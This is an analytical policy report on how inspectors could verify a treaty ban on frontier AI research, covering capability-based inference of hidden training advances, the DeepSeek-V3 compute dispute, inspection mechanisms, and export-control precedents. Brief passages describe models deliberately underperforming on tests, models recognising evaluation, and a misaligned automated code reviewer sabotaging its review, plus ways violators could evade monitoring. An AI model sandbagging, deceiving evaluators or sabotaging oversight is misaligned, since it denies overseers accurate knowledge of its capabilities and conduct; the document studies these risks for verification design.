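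The rules on using existing models matter as much as the rules on training. A company that only runs a finished model never reaches the FLOP thresholds in the MIRI draft, yet running a model is how a company would automate AI research. Even if inspectors confirm that a data centre only answers users' questions, as its owner declared, some users could be asking for a better optimiser, the code to test it and an analysis of the results. The hardware would look the same whatever users asked for, so a ban on automated research would require some way of monitoring what people ask models to do.

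A ban on one kind of research also leaves the chips free for another. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computers because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers shifted compute to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should consider what happens to the compute that new controls free up. States in an agreement would face the same question about every data centre they closed to frontier training but left running.

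Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators to develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads. That could work for large registered sites, but it would not reach a cluster of 16 H100s, which could be enough for a small automated laboratory if someone obtained an expert-level model. By the rough estimate above, eight of the chips could run about 95 AI researchers. The other eight could handle the published experiments behind about half of the innovations in Barnett's list. The laboratory would not need to attempt the two-year training run that the 16-chip limit is meant to deter, because it could send its discoveries to someone with more chips.

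## Inferring hidden advances from a model's capabilities

A laboratory that secretly discovers a better training method gains little until someone trains a model with it. If inspectors can test that model and find it far more capable than its declared training compute suggests, either the developer used something outsiders don't know about or the declaration is false.

### From test scores to an unexplained factor

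Inspectors first measure the model's capability. They then estimate how much compute known methods would need to reach the same level, using earlier models for which they know both the compute and the scores. They divide that estimate by the declared compute, and divide again by the improvement in public methods since the earlier models came out:

unexplained factor = compute known methods would need ÷ (declared compute × public progress)

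A hypothetical developer declares a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and the model scores as well as models that needed 30 times as much compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a year earlier. Public methods became three times as efficient over the year, so a factor of 10 remains unexplained. The same scores could result from a secret method that makes training ten times as efficient or from a run that actually used 10^25 FLOP.

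### Putting models on one scale

A single test can't rank models that all score near zero or near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI's capability index uses the same approach. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on a benchmark with a shallow slope and from 25% to 72% on one with a steep slope.

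The index uses no information about compute, so inspectors can compare a model's score with its compute without circular reasoning. The index's measurement errors are fairly small. For example, Epoch AI puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 161, with a 90% interval of 159 to 164.

Converting points into compute is harder. Inspectors need to know how much capability rises with compute when nothing else changes. *Rosetta Stone* estimated this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each a family of different sizes built with one recipe, using the equation

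C = k × log(F) + b

Here F is training compute, k describes how strongly capability depends on it, and b reflects the quality of the methods. A hidden advance would show up as an unusually high b. With the average k, roughly converted to the current index, a tenfold increase in compute adds about nine points, so a three-point error in a model's score would change the inferred compute by a factor of about two.

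The uncertainty in k is a larger source of error. The value of k was 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain the low value. A capability gap that implies 30 times the compute at the average k implies 17 times at the highest k and 117 times at the lowest.

Inspectors could also use individual benchmarks to estimate a model's training compute. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks and reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores, as described in *Estimation*. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, accuracy rises by about 17 points,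 but the results are much more scattered.

Inspectors can't use compute figures inferred from scores as reference data, because those inferences already assume the relationship between compute and scores that inspectors want to test. For the reference models, they need figures based on operation counts or chip time, like the two estimates for Olmo 3. Estimates from chip time also depend on the share of peak speed the chips reached, which is typically 30 to 50%. Epoch AI's 90% error bands for its estimates are a factor of 3 either way when the developer reports the details, 10 when some details are ambiguous, and 31 when the estimate rests mostly on guesses.

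### When the signal survives

Honest developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Even after they allowed for each model's compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile among those from ten major developers used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the difference was 186-fold.

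If this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of models lie within a factor of about 11 of the average on MMLU-Pro and about 29 on mathematics. Those figures are close to Epoch AI's two wider error bands. The table applies all three bands to the invented example. It also assumes that the estimate of public progress could be wrong by a factor of two either way, independently of the error the bands represent.

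| Error in the compute that known methods would need | 90% range for the unexplained factor of 10 | Smallest factor that would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 either way | 2.7 to 37 | 3.7 |
| Factor of 10 either way | 0.9 to 110 | 11 |
| Factor of 31 either way | 0.3 to 330 | 33 |

If the range includes 1, the model's capabilities may not need a hidden advance to explain them. The range excludes 1 by a wide margin in the first row, barely includes it in the second and easily includes it in the third. Given the variation that Mertens and colleagues measured, a realistic inspection would match the second row at best.

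False alarms would add up if inspectors tested many models. Suppose they test 200 models, ten of which used a hidden method worth a factor of 10, and investigate every model with an unexplained factor of at least 10. With the errors in the second row, they would investigate about five of the violators' ten models and about 11 of the honest developers' 190.

The variation could be even larger among the models an agreement would allow. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, but methods matter much more for smaller models. Over the period they studied, the compute needed for one fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would limit everyone to models well below the size of today's largest, and efficiency varies most among these smaller models.

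Gundlach and colleagues showed that measured progress depends on the design used for comparison, so inspectors would also need reference models close to the tested one in size and design.

An agreement could also reduce some of the errors. Inspectors would know the compute used in monitored runs much more precisely than outsiders do now. If the research ban worked, public progress would nearly stop, and inspectors would no longer have to guess how much of a capability gain came from it.

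### Other explanations for the excess

A high score can have causes other than a secret method. The table shows how each of these would affect the result and whether it would break an agreement like MIRI's draft.

| Explanation | Effect on the unexplained factor | Would it break the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared compute | Raises it | Yes, if the true total required approval or exceeded a ban |
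| Better data | Raises it | Only if the research ban covers data |
| Distillation from another model | Raises it | Not if the other model was legal and the new training stayed within the limits |
| More compute at the time of use | Raises it | Not the training limits, though it could break rules on use |
| Training on the test | Raises it | Not by itself, but it could break rules on testing |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | Not by itself, but it could conceal a breach |

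Better data is hard to separate from better algorithms. Scher suggests that an agreement might restrict improvements in data, but expects them to be hard to define and detect. The pattern of a model's scores across benchmarks gives some indication of which kind of improvement it had. *Rosetta Stone* found that several Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that uses images, than their overall capability predicted. A model that stands out only in mathematics may have had specialised training data, whereas a general improvement in method should raise most scores.

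*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that a distilled model's capabilities do not reflect the size of its own training run. For that reason, *Rosetta Stone* left distilled models out of its estimates of algorithmic progress. If a distilled model were more capable than its training compute would predict, inspectors would have to identify the teacher, the model it was distilled from. The extra capability may be innocent if the teacher was an old model that anyone could download, but a secret teacher trained above the cap would itself breach the agreement.

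A model can also score higher because it does more computation while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that testing with one fixed compute budget can come close to a model's best performance on some benchmarks but miss large gains on others. Allowing repeated answers, or giving feedback after a wrong one, also changed the results. The study recommends comparing models under the same procedure and over the same wide range of budgets. As a simple alternative, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute.

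GPT-5 shows how far training compute and capability can diverge. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, because OpenAI put more post-training into a smaller model. But GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the index, so inspectors who assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute adds nine points would have inferred that it took more than 20 times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

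Training a model on test questions can have a similar effect. If leaked questions raised a model's GPQA Diamond score by six points, its training run would look about three times as large as it was. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively than others do. Inspectors could write new questions and keep them secret, but they would have to test the reference models on them too.

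Conversely, a developer could hide a tenfold advance by training its model to underperform by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond. The model might even underperform without instruction. Scher notes that AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and that current tests are not robust to this. A normal score is therefore weak evidence that a developer has obeyed the rules.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

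DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. Pretraining therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted to American export rules, at a cost of $5.576 million. The company said these figures exclude earlier research and test runs.

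The figures surprised many experts. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same comparison and thought V3 looked like the stronger model.

For these two models, the inference leaves a large unexplained factor. Epoch AI's index puts V3 at 133 and Llama 3.1 405B at 129. Llama's training used 11 times V3's declared compute, and would have needed about 2.8 times as much to close the four-point gap, which makes a total factor of about 31. Llama came out five months before V3, and public progress over that time explains a factor of 1.6 at threefold growth a year, or 2.7 at tenfold. That leaves a factor of between 12 and 20 unexplained, enough to stand out in the second row of the table. But the error intervals of the two scores overlap, and if the models were equally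 capable, the unexplained factor would be only about 4 to 7.

Some people concluded that DeepSeek was hiding chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, believed DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not discuss them because of American export controls. Elon Musk replied, "Obviously". SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but that only about 10,000 of them were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which used some of them for trading.

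The critics counted every chip DeepSeek could use, while DeepSeek declared the compute for one training run, so both sides could be right. But a fleet that large would have made it easy to do more training than DeepSeek declared. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 20,000 H800s and H100s could have repeated all of V3's training in about six days.

In early 2025, Epoch AI judged the accusation of underreporting implausible. The declared chip-hours match the number of operations if the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed, an unimpressive rate, so if anything the run took more chip-hours than one would expect. Epoch AI also compared V3 with Llama 3 70B, which had used about twice the compute and performed much worse, and attributed the difference to methods that the Llama model lacked. DeepSeek had published one of the most important of these, a more efficient form of attention, with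 V2 in 2024. An inspector who assumed an average rate of public progress would have found V3 suspicious, even though DeepSeek's earlier papers offered a good explanation.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) later checked the declaration against general scaling formulas. The formulas gave 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the declared 2.8 million.

These checks show that the declaration is plausible, but they can't prove it. Anyone can count the parameters in V3's published weights, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it trained the model on. Training on twice as many tokens would have doubled the compute without changing the size of the weights file. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in the R1 series, and the declared hours don't appear to include that model's training.

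*How DeepSeek Did It* reports that DeepSeek's researchers later gave a fuller account of their methods, again describing a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Nobody has publicly shown that the declaration was false, and no inspector has confirmed it from DeepSeek's records.

Outside estimates of R1's additional training were less accurate. Epoch AI had to take some settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper. Its assumptions implied about 524 million attempts to answer questions during the main reinforcement learning stage, roughly 100 times the number DeepSeek later reported. It estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's figure.

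R1 also shows that inspectors could miss an important advance. It uses the same base model as V3 but scores 6.6 points higher on the index, a gain that would normally take about five times the compute. Even by Epoch AI's high estimate, the reinforcement learning added less than 40% to V3's compute. If DeepSeek had kept the method secret, the unexplained factor would have been about 4, well below the 11 needed to stand out in the second row. Inspectors would have been more likely to notice the advance by comparing R1 directly with V3, although part of the gain came from R1's longer reasoning before each answer.

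### Access and timing

Inspectors can infer hidden advances from a model's capabilities only if they can test the model. Scher points out that evaluations can't detect a project that is entirely secret, though rules could require developers to give inspectors access before release. Even then, a developer could submit a weaker model and keep its best one for its own research.

The evidence also arrives late. By the time inspectors have a model to test, the developer has already found the method and completed a training run with it, and staff or spies may have passed the method on. Watching the trend across many models could provide a warning without any one developer declaring an advance, but this takes time too. *Rosetta Stone* tested this on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the statistical model detected the change within two to three months.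 But when progress did not accelerate, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. An agreement that reduced the number of new models would also leave less data for detecting a change.

Scher concludes that test results can show only that inspectors should investigate further. For DeepSeek-V3, inspectors would have examined the training code, the data and the chip records, which could have confirmed the number of tokens and revealed any undeclared runs.

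## Inspecting research directly through people, code and training runs

A laboratory can use a secret method for months before it has a model that anyone could test. Inspectors might learn more, and sooner, by examining the researchers, their code and the training runs that apply their results. Scher catalogues 28 ways to do this in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, using the MIRI draft treaty as the test case.

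Scher ranks the mechanisms by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Nobody has yet used them to enforce a ban on AI research. In a talk a year earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher called this part of the treaty one of its weak points and the list of remedies a "kitchen sink approach". The table groups all 28 mechanisms by what inspectors would observe.

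| What inspectors observe | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| People (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; search warrants and inspections; lie detection; sting operations; public orders from leaders to comply |
| Declared organisations (12) | Automated code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces; record-keeping; signed statements from staff; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; capability tests; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories |
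| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what people ask models to do; review of training data; classification of workloads; limits on which models a chip can run |
| Nothing directly (3) | Preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research; preventing their spread; securing existing algorithms and data |

### Witnesses, interviews and spies

Few people can improve the most advanced AI systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A treaty body could track groups of this size.

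Whistleblowing is among the easiest mechanisms to set up and needs no new technology. Governments would create confidential channels and protect the people who use them. The MIRI draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented reporting and offer asylum to informants and their families. Paying informants might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Scher and colleagues warn that states may see such payments as bribing their citizens to betray them.

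Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees what their employer has told inspectors. An engineer who knows of a cluster missing from the declaration could then report that one lie without revealing anything else.

The chance that somebody talks depends on how many people know. If N people know about a violation, and each has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, then

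chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. If each person on a secret project of that size independently had a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, a figure invented for illustration, the project would have a 76% chance of exposure within a year. With 20 people, the chance falls to about 10%. A state can reduce both the number of people able to expose the project and the chance that each of them does by picking loyal staff, watching them and telling most of them very little.

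Interviews can work even when nobody wants to talk. Inspectors ask researchers about their recent work, then compare the answers with one another and with employment records. The cost depends mostly on how many researchers are interviewed. If one team does two interviews a day, 220 days a year, about 45 teams could interview 5,000 researchers every three months. Covering everyone who attends the main conferences would take more than 600 teams.

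People can also lie in interviews. The MIRI draft would let officials from the researcher's own country oversee interviews to prevent abuse, but a researcher on a secret government project would then be speaking in front of that government. Scher proposes funding research into better lie detection, but concedes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the results.

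Intelligence services can intercept messages, recruit informants and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals without the suspect's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But a government may be unable to share its evidence without exposing the source, so other states would have to take its word.

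Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a government would struggle to recruit many top researchers unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective ways to find covert projects, but still expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

### Inside a declared company

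Under the MIRI draft, companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek could keep running their existing models but not make them more capable. Much of their everyday engineering would still resemble the forbidden work. Scher proposes that such companies declare themselves and accept close monitoring.

The most promising tool is automated code review. An AI system would read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would not see the rest, which protects trade secrets. Software companies already use similar tools to find bugs, so much of the technology exists. But it is hard to prove that the system has access to everything the company runs. The system could also miss a violation because it isn't capable enough, be fooled by deceptive code or, if it is misaligned, sabotage the review.

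Resident auditors would be more intrusive. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, where they walk around, talk to staff and read the daily logs. An auditor at an AI company might notice that a team is using chips that its stated project doesn't need. But under the MIRI draft the United States and China would supply the auditors, so OpenAI could have Chinese officials in its offices. The auditors also wouldn't see work that staff did elsewhere.

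Companies could also register research plans before starting work. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, because a company that meant to cheat would leave the forbidden project off the register. But if inspectors later found the project, the company could hardly claim ignorance. Signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions would cost almost nothing, but Scher expects them to be useless against a highly competent violator.

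### Blocking a method without detecting its discovery

Suppose a few researchers with 16 unregistered H100s secretly find a method that makes training ten times as efficient. To get the full benefit, they need a large training run, and inspectors monitor nearly all the large clusters.

On those clusters, developers would have to submit their training code for review. A reviewer, probably an automated one, would check that every algorithm in it was either already known or irrelevant to general-purpose AI. The secret method would fail the review, and the run could not go ahead. Scher values this check because it can stop covert researchers from scaling up their results even if every attempt to find them has failed.

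The discoverers could still use their own chips. With the new method, 16 H100s could match the forbidden two-year run in about 73 days. A state with a large secret data centre could avoid the review altogether.

Some improvements also don't look like new algorithms. The clip ratio that R1 depended on, for example, is a single number in the settings, and a team that found a better value through forbidden experiments could submit it as an ordinary choice. The team could do the same with a better mix of training data, because the methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use.

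Registered chips also run finished models, which could be doing forbidden research. Classifiers could read users' requests, the models' answers and the models' use of other software, and flag anything that looks like an attempt to improve AI. Many AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse. Scher thinks adding AI research to these scans would be fairly easy, but that proving to outsiders that the scans cover everything would be very hard. Users could disguise their requests, and the inspection system would also read honest users' conversations.

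Another option is to let chips run only approved models. MIRI reports that auditors who know the details of a data centre's hardware and software can reproduce a model's output exactly, which makes it harder to swap in another model. But nobody can yet prove that an approved model is incapable of AI research. The nearest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record.

Power and memory use can also help distinguish training from ordinary use without anyone reading what is on the chip. That would be enough to enforce a ban on all training, but inspectors could not tell from this data whether a permitted training run was testing a forbidden idea.

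### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a covert state project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and a small group of academics or other researchers with few resources. Scher does not rate how well each mechanism would work against each of them, but the descriptions imply roughly the following.

| Mechanism | Covert state project | Known company | Small independent group |
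|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Depends on the staff's loyalty and fear | Strong, with hundreds of possible witnesses | Weak, because few people know and they may share a cause |
| Intelligence | The main hope | A useful backup | Useful if the group recruits or publishes |
| Code review and auditors | No effect | Strong | No effect unless the group declares itself |
| Review of training runs | Keeps the method off registered chips | Strong | Prevents large-scale use |
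| Monitoring of requests to models | Covers registered chips only | Strong if complete | Misses downloaded models on private chips |

A known company is the easiest case, since inspectors know where it is and it has a business to lose. Independent researchers are harder to find, but Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they find an entirely new approach to AI. Some may also reveal themselves by publishing their results out of conviction.

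In both cases, the law itself would deter much of the research, because most researchers and investors would leave a field where they could go to prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If research compute fell by as much, progress would be between about 3 and 10 times slower under the square-root rule from *Agreements Have a Clock*. A research ban could therefore be worth having even if some people broke it.

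The threat of prison does little against a state project, because the government running it also decides whom to prosecute.

### Small data centres that nobody has declared

Secret data centres are the hardest problem in the catalogue. A violator can use hidden chips both to test ideas and to run AI systems that think of new ones, and no check on declared chips can detect the hidden chips.

A state that expected an agreement could set some chips aside before registration began. Inspectors might not find a thousand H100s, which would be one 20,000th of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. At the Olmo team's efficiency, those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

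The chips might also be inside a military base. Barnett notes that states unwilling to open military data centres may also refuse access to classified research programmes. A state that refused could not prove it was complying with the agreement, even if it was, and its rivals might start their own secret projects in response.

For now, a hidden data centre still needs skilled researchers, who might reveal it. AI systems that could do all the research would remove most of these potential witnesses. By the earlier rough estimate of 12 automated researchers per H100, half of the thousand hidden chips could run about 6,000 of them, slightly more than the combined technical staff of all the leading companies, while the other half ran experiments. Only a few managers and technicians would then count towards N in the whistleblowing formula.

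Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including those who build and maintain the data centre. They also raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers", AI engineers trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that training, but that person would become another potential witness. For Scher, another advantage of automation is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Such monitoring helps only on chips that inspectors know about.

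Scher would therefore try to prevent anyone from building such systems. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But no test can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. Barnett adds that once a dangerous model exists, other states may never be able to confirm that its owner has deleted every copy, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. There may be little time left for this approach, because AI systems already do a growing share of the leading companies' research.

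### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of a treaty without inspectors. Britain's original draft would have banned research and included on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

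The Soviet bioweapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts its staff at about 65,000, yet outsiders could see very little. Laboratories and fermentation tanks are also used to make vaccines and medicines, and many of the sites did produce them. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, analysts could identify bunkers in satellite images, but the ordinary-looking buildings nearby included a factory that could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months.

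The state hid the programme from its own staff as well. Scientists could not discuss their work with neighbouring laboratories, and newcomers often didn't know that the work was for weapons. Those who advanced passed through four levels of secrecy, but few ever learned everything that went on even in their own institute. Many objected in private but had nobody to tell. At the invented rate of 0.5% a year, about 325 of the 65,000 workers would have reported the programme annually, but almost 18 years passed before a senior scientist escaped.

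Western governments had clues. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but four informants, including a doctor, gave American intelligence accounts that pointed to the site. Even so, the CIA's head of arms control said the intelligence estimates from the 1980s "never had a whole lot of credibility".

That changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a weapons institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the programme's supposedly civilian branch, defected to the United States in 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* concludes that only the defections of 1989 and 1992 revealed the programme's full size.

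Even this evidence did not end the programme. American and British officials raised the programme with the Soviet leadership up to 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Internal papers in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to cover it up. They let foreign experts visit selected sites, where staff had hidden equipment and memorised false explanations. The visitors still saw chambers for testing aerosols and far stronger containment than the work they were told about required. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but negotiations over access to the military laboratories collapsed, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

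Inspectors with more power did better in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its biological weapons, cleaned the sites and made its scientists sign a document threatening them with execution if they talked. Although only about 500 people had worked on the programme, United Nations inspectors still found enough evidence to force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. Smithson argues that their success disproved the common belief that biological inspections can't work. But Iraq had just lost a war, and neither the United States nor China would accept inspections on those terms.

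The Iraqi programme had also made large purchases, including about 40 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria. A secret AI project could leave a similar trail by buying chips, but its methods would leave no such trail. The project could also be much smaller than the Soviet programme, with far fewer people who might defect.

### The inspections nobody has requested

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. This may be because the threat of inspection deters cheating. States may also hesitate even when they have good reason for suspicion, because demanding an inspection is a serious accusation, may expose their sources and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

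The MIRI draft borrows the idea and would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors.

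The day's notice hampers inspections of research more than inspections of hardware. Nobody could easily move a thousand chips out of a watched site, but staff could delete code and experiment logs in minutes. An unannounced search would be more likely to find these records, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could authorise searches. The two powers would then not need to agree on each search, although the host would still have to let the inspectors in.

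### Deciding which research to forbid

Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban. The MIRI draft sets no threshold for how much a training method must improve AI's capability or efficiency before the restrictions apply. The Transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so their work might have passed as exempt research on an application.

A numerical rule would also have problems. Suppose the ban covered any method that at least doubled training efficiency. The gain from a method like the Transformer depends on the size of the training run, so officials would have to choose the scale at which to measure it, then run the experiments that the treaty forbids.

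The draft's technical body would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as the field changed. People who accidentally reached a forbidden result would have a secure way to report it. Researchers who registered their plans would get an early ruling, but officials would often be guessing because, as Scher concedes, the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

A broader ban is easier to verify. If all training were illegal, inspectors would only have to distinguish training from the use of finished models, but the ban would also stop much harmless science. A narrower ban would allow that science, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose and likely effect of each experiment.

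### Surveillance, repression and lost science

Scher acknowledges that governments could use these mechanisms to persecute opponents, suppress legitimate research, spy on people or steal secrets. Well-meaning officials could also do damage with badly written rules. Scher argues that the risk varies widely between mechanisms. A whistleblower channel intrudes on almost nobody, whereas monitoring software on researchers' computers would need strict safeguards. Automated reviews could keep most material private by calling in a human only when something looked wrong. Scher leaves designing these safeguards in detail to future work.

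Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism more directly. Without an agreement, they argue, a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it, which would threaten freedom more than inspections would. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that joint control, narrow powers and openness could limit abuse. The first argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Such powers do have precedents, but governments have abused those powers too.

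The draft also requires each member state to set up an agency to monitor researchers and punish violations. A repressive government could use that agency against critics while protecting its own secret project. The Soviet Union watched its scientists closely while violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

Scher and colleagues hope that the ban would do negligible damage to legitimate science outside AI, but accept that it may have to be broad within AI. They suggest paying researchers who lose their work, and cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. These payments would make researchers less likely to join a secret project, but would not replace the discoveries they might have made.

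Restrictions on movement would cause a further conflict. In the 2025 talk, Scher suggested that governments could adapt their measures against defection by intelligence and military staff to cover people with critical AI knowledge. That might keep such people away from countries outside the agreement, but it would also give a government that was breaking the agreement a legal reason to stop a whistleblower at the border.

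## Export controls on know-how and their enforcement record

Many governments already use export control laws to restrict what researchers may teach, email or carry abroad. These laws now cover the knowledge needed to make weapons and sensitive machinery as well as the goods themselves. An agreement that banned some AI research could borrow definitions and licensing procedures from these laws, and past cases show how authorities have caught people passing on knowledge illegally.

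### When knowledge counts as an export

Governments list goods that need an export licence, such as missile parts and certain lasers. They usually also control the related technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Much of this technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. For example, know-how about high-quality carbon fibre helps to make both sports equipment and machinery for producing weapons-grade nuclear material (Scott, Peel and colleagues, 2020, *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers*).

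An intangible technology transfer happens when someone shares controlled know-how by email, file access, teaching or conversation rather than by shipping goods. If someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, American law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains the rule in *Export Controls* (2022). An engineer can release source code by letting a colleague read it on a screen or describing it aloud. The Commerce Department's version of the rule covers source code, which programmers read and write, but not the object code that a computer runs.

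The law does not cover published information, ordinary university teaching or fundamental research. Research is fundamental if scientists would normally publish the results and have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or national security reasons. An American company that posted its best AI training method online would therefore need no licence, even though every foreign government could read it. If the method were on a control list and the company kept it secret, explaining it to one foreign employee could be a crime.

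Researchers and officials sometimes disagree about which work is fundamental. By 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had made a strain of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, and the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before he could send the paper to the journal *Science*. He got the licence under protest, then argued in court that the work was fundamental and that researchers should decide this themselves. The court ruled against him in 2013. It found that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that states could not enforce the rules if each researcher decided when they applied. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 because Fouchier had already received the licence and published the paper. This left unsettled whether the work was fundamental and who should decide.

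### One licensing decision

Suppose an American company hires a foreign engineer on a work visa to improve a drone's navigation software. The engineer needs to read the source code, but the company has to answer several questions before granting access.

The company first checks the engineer's legal status. American citizens, lawful permanent residents and some refugees are not foreign persons under the rules, so the company could show them the code without a licence. A visa holder is a foreign person, so the company then checks whether the code is public or comes from fundamental research. This code is secret and commercial, so neither exclusion applies.

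Next, the company has to find out which department controls the technology. The State Department controls military items and their technical data, while the Commerce Department controls dual-use items and less sensitive military ones. The two departments treat the engineer's nationality differently. If the engineer was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, Commerce counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so the release is an export to Canada. State counts every country where the engineer has held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, so the same release is also an export to Iran.

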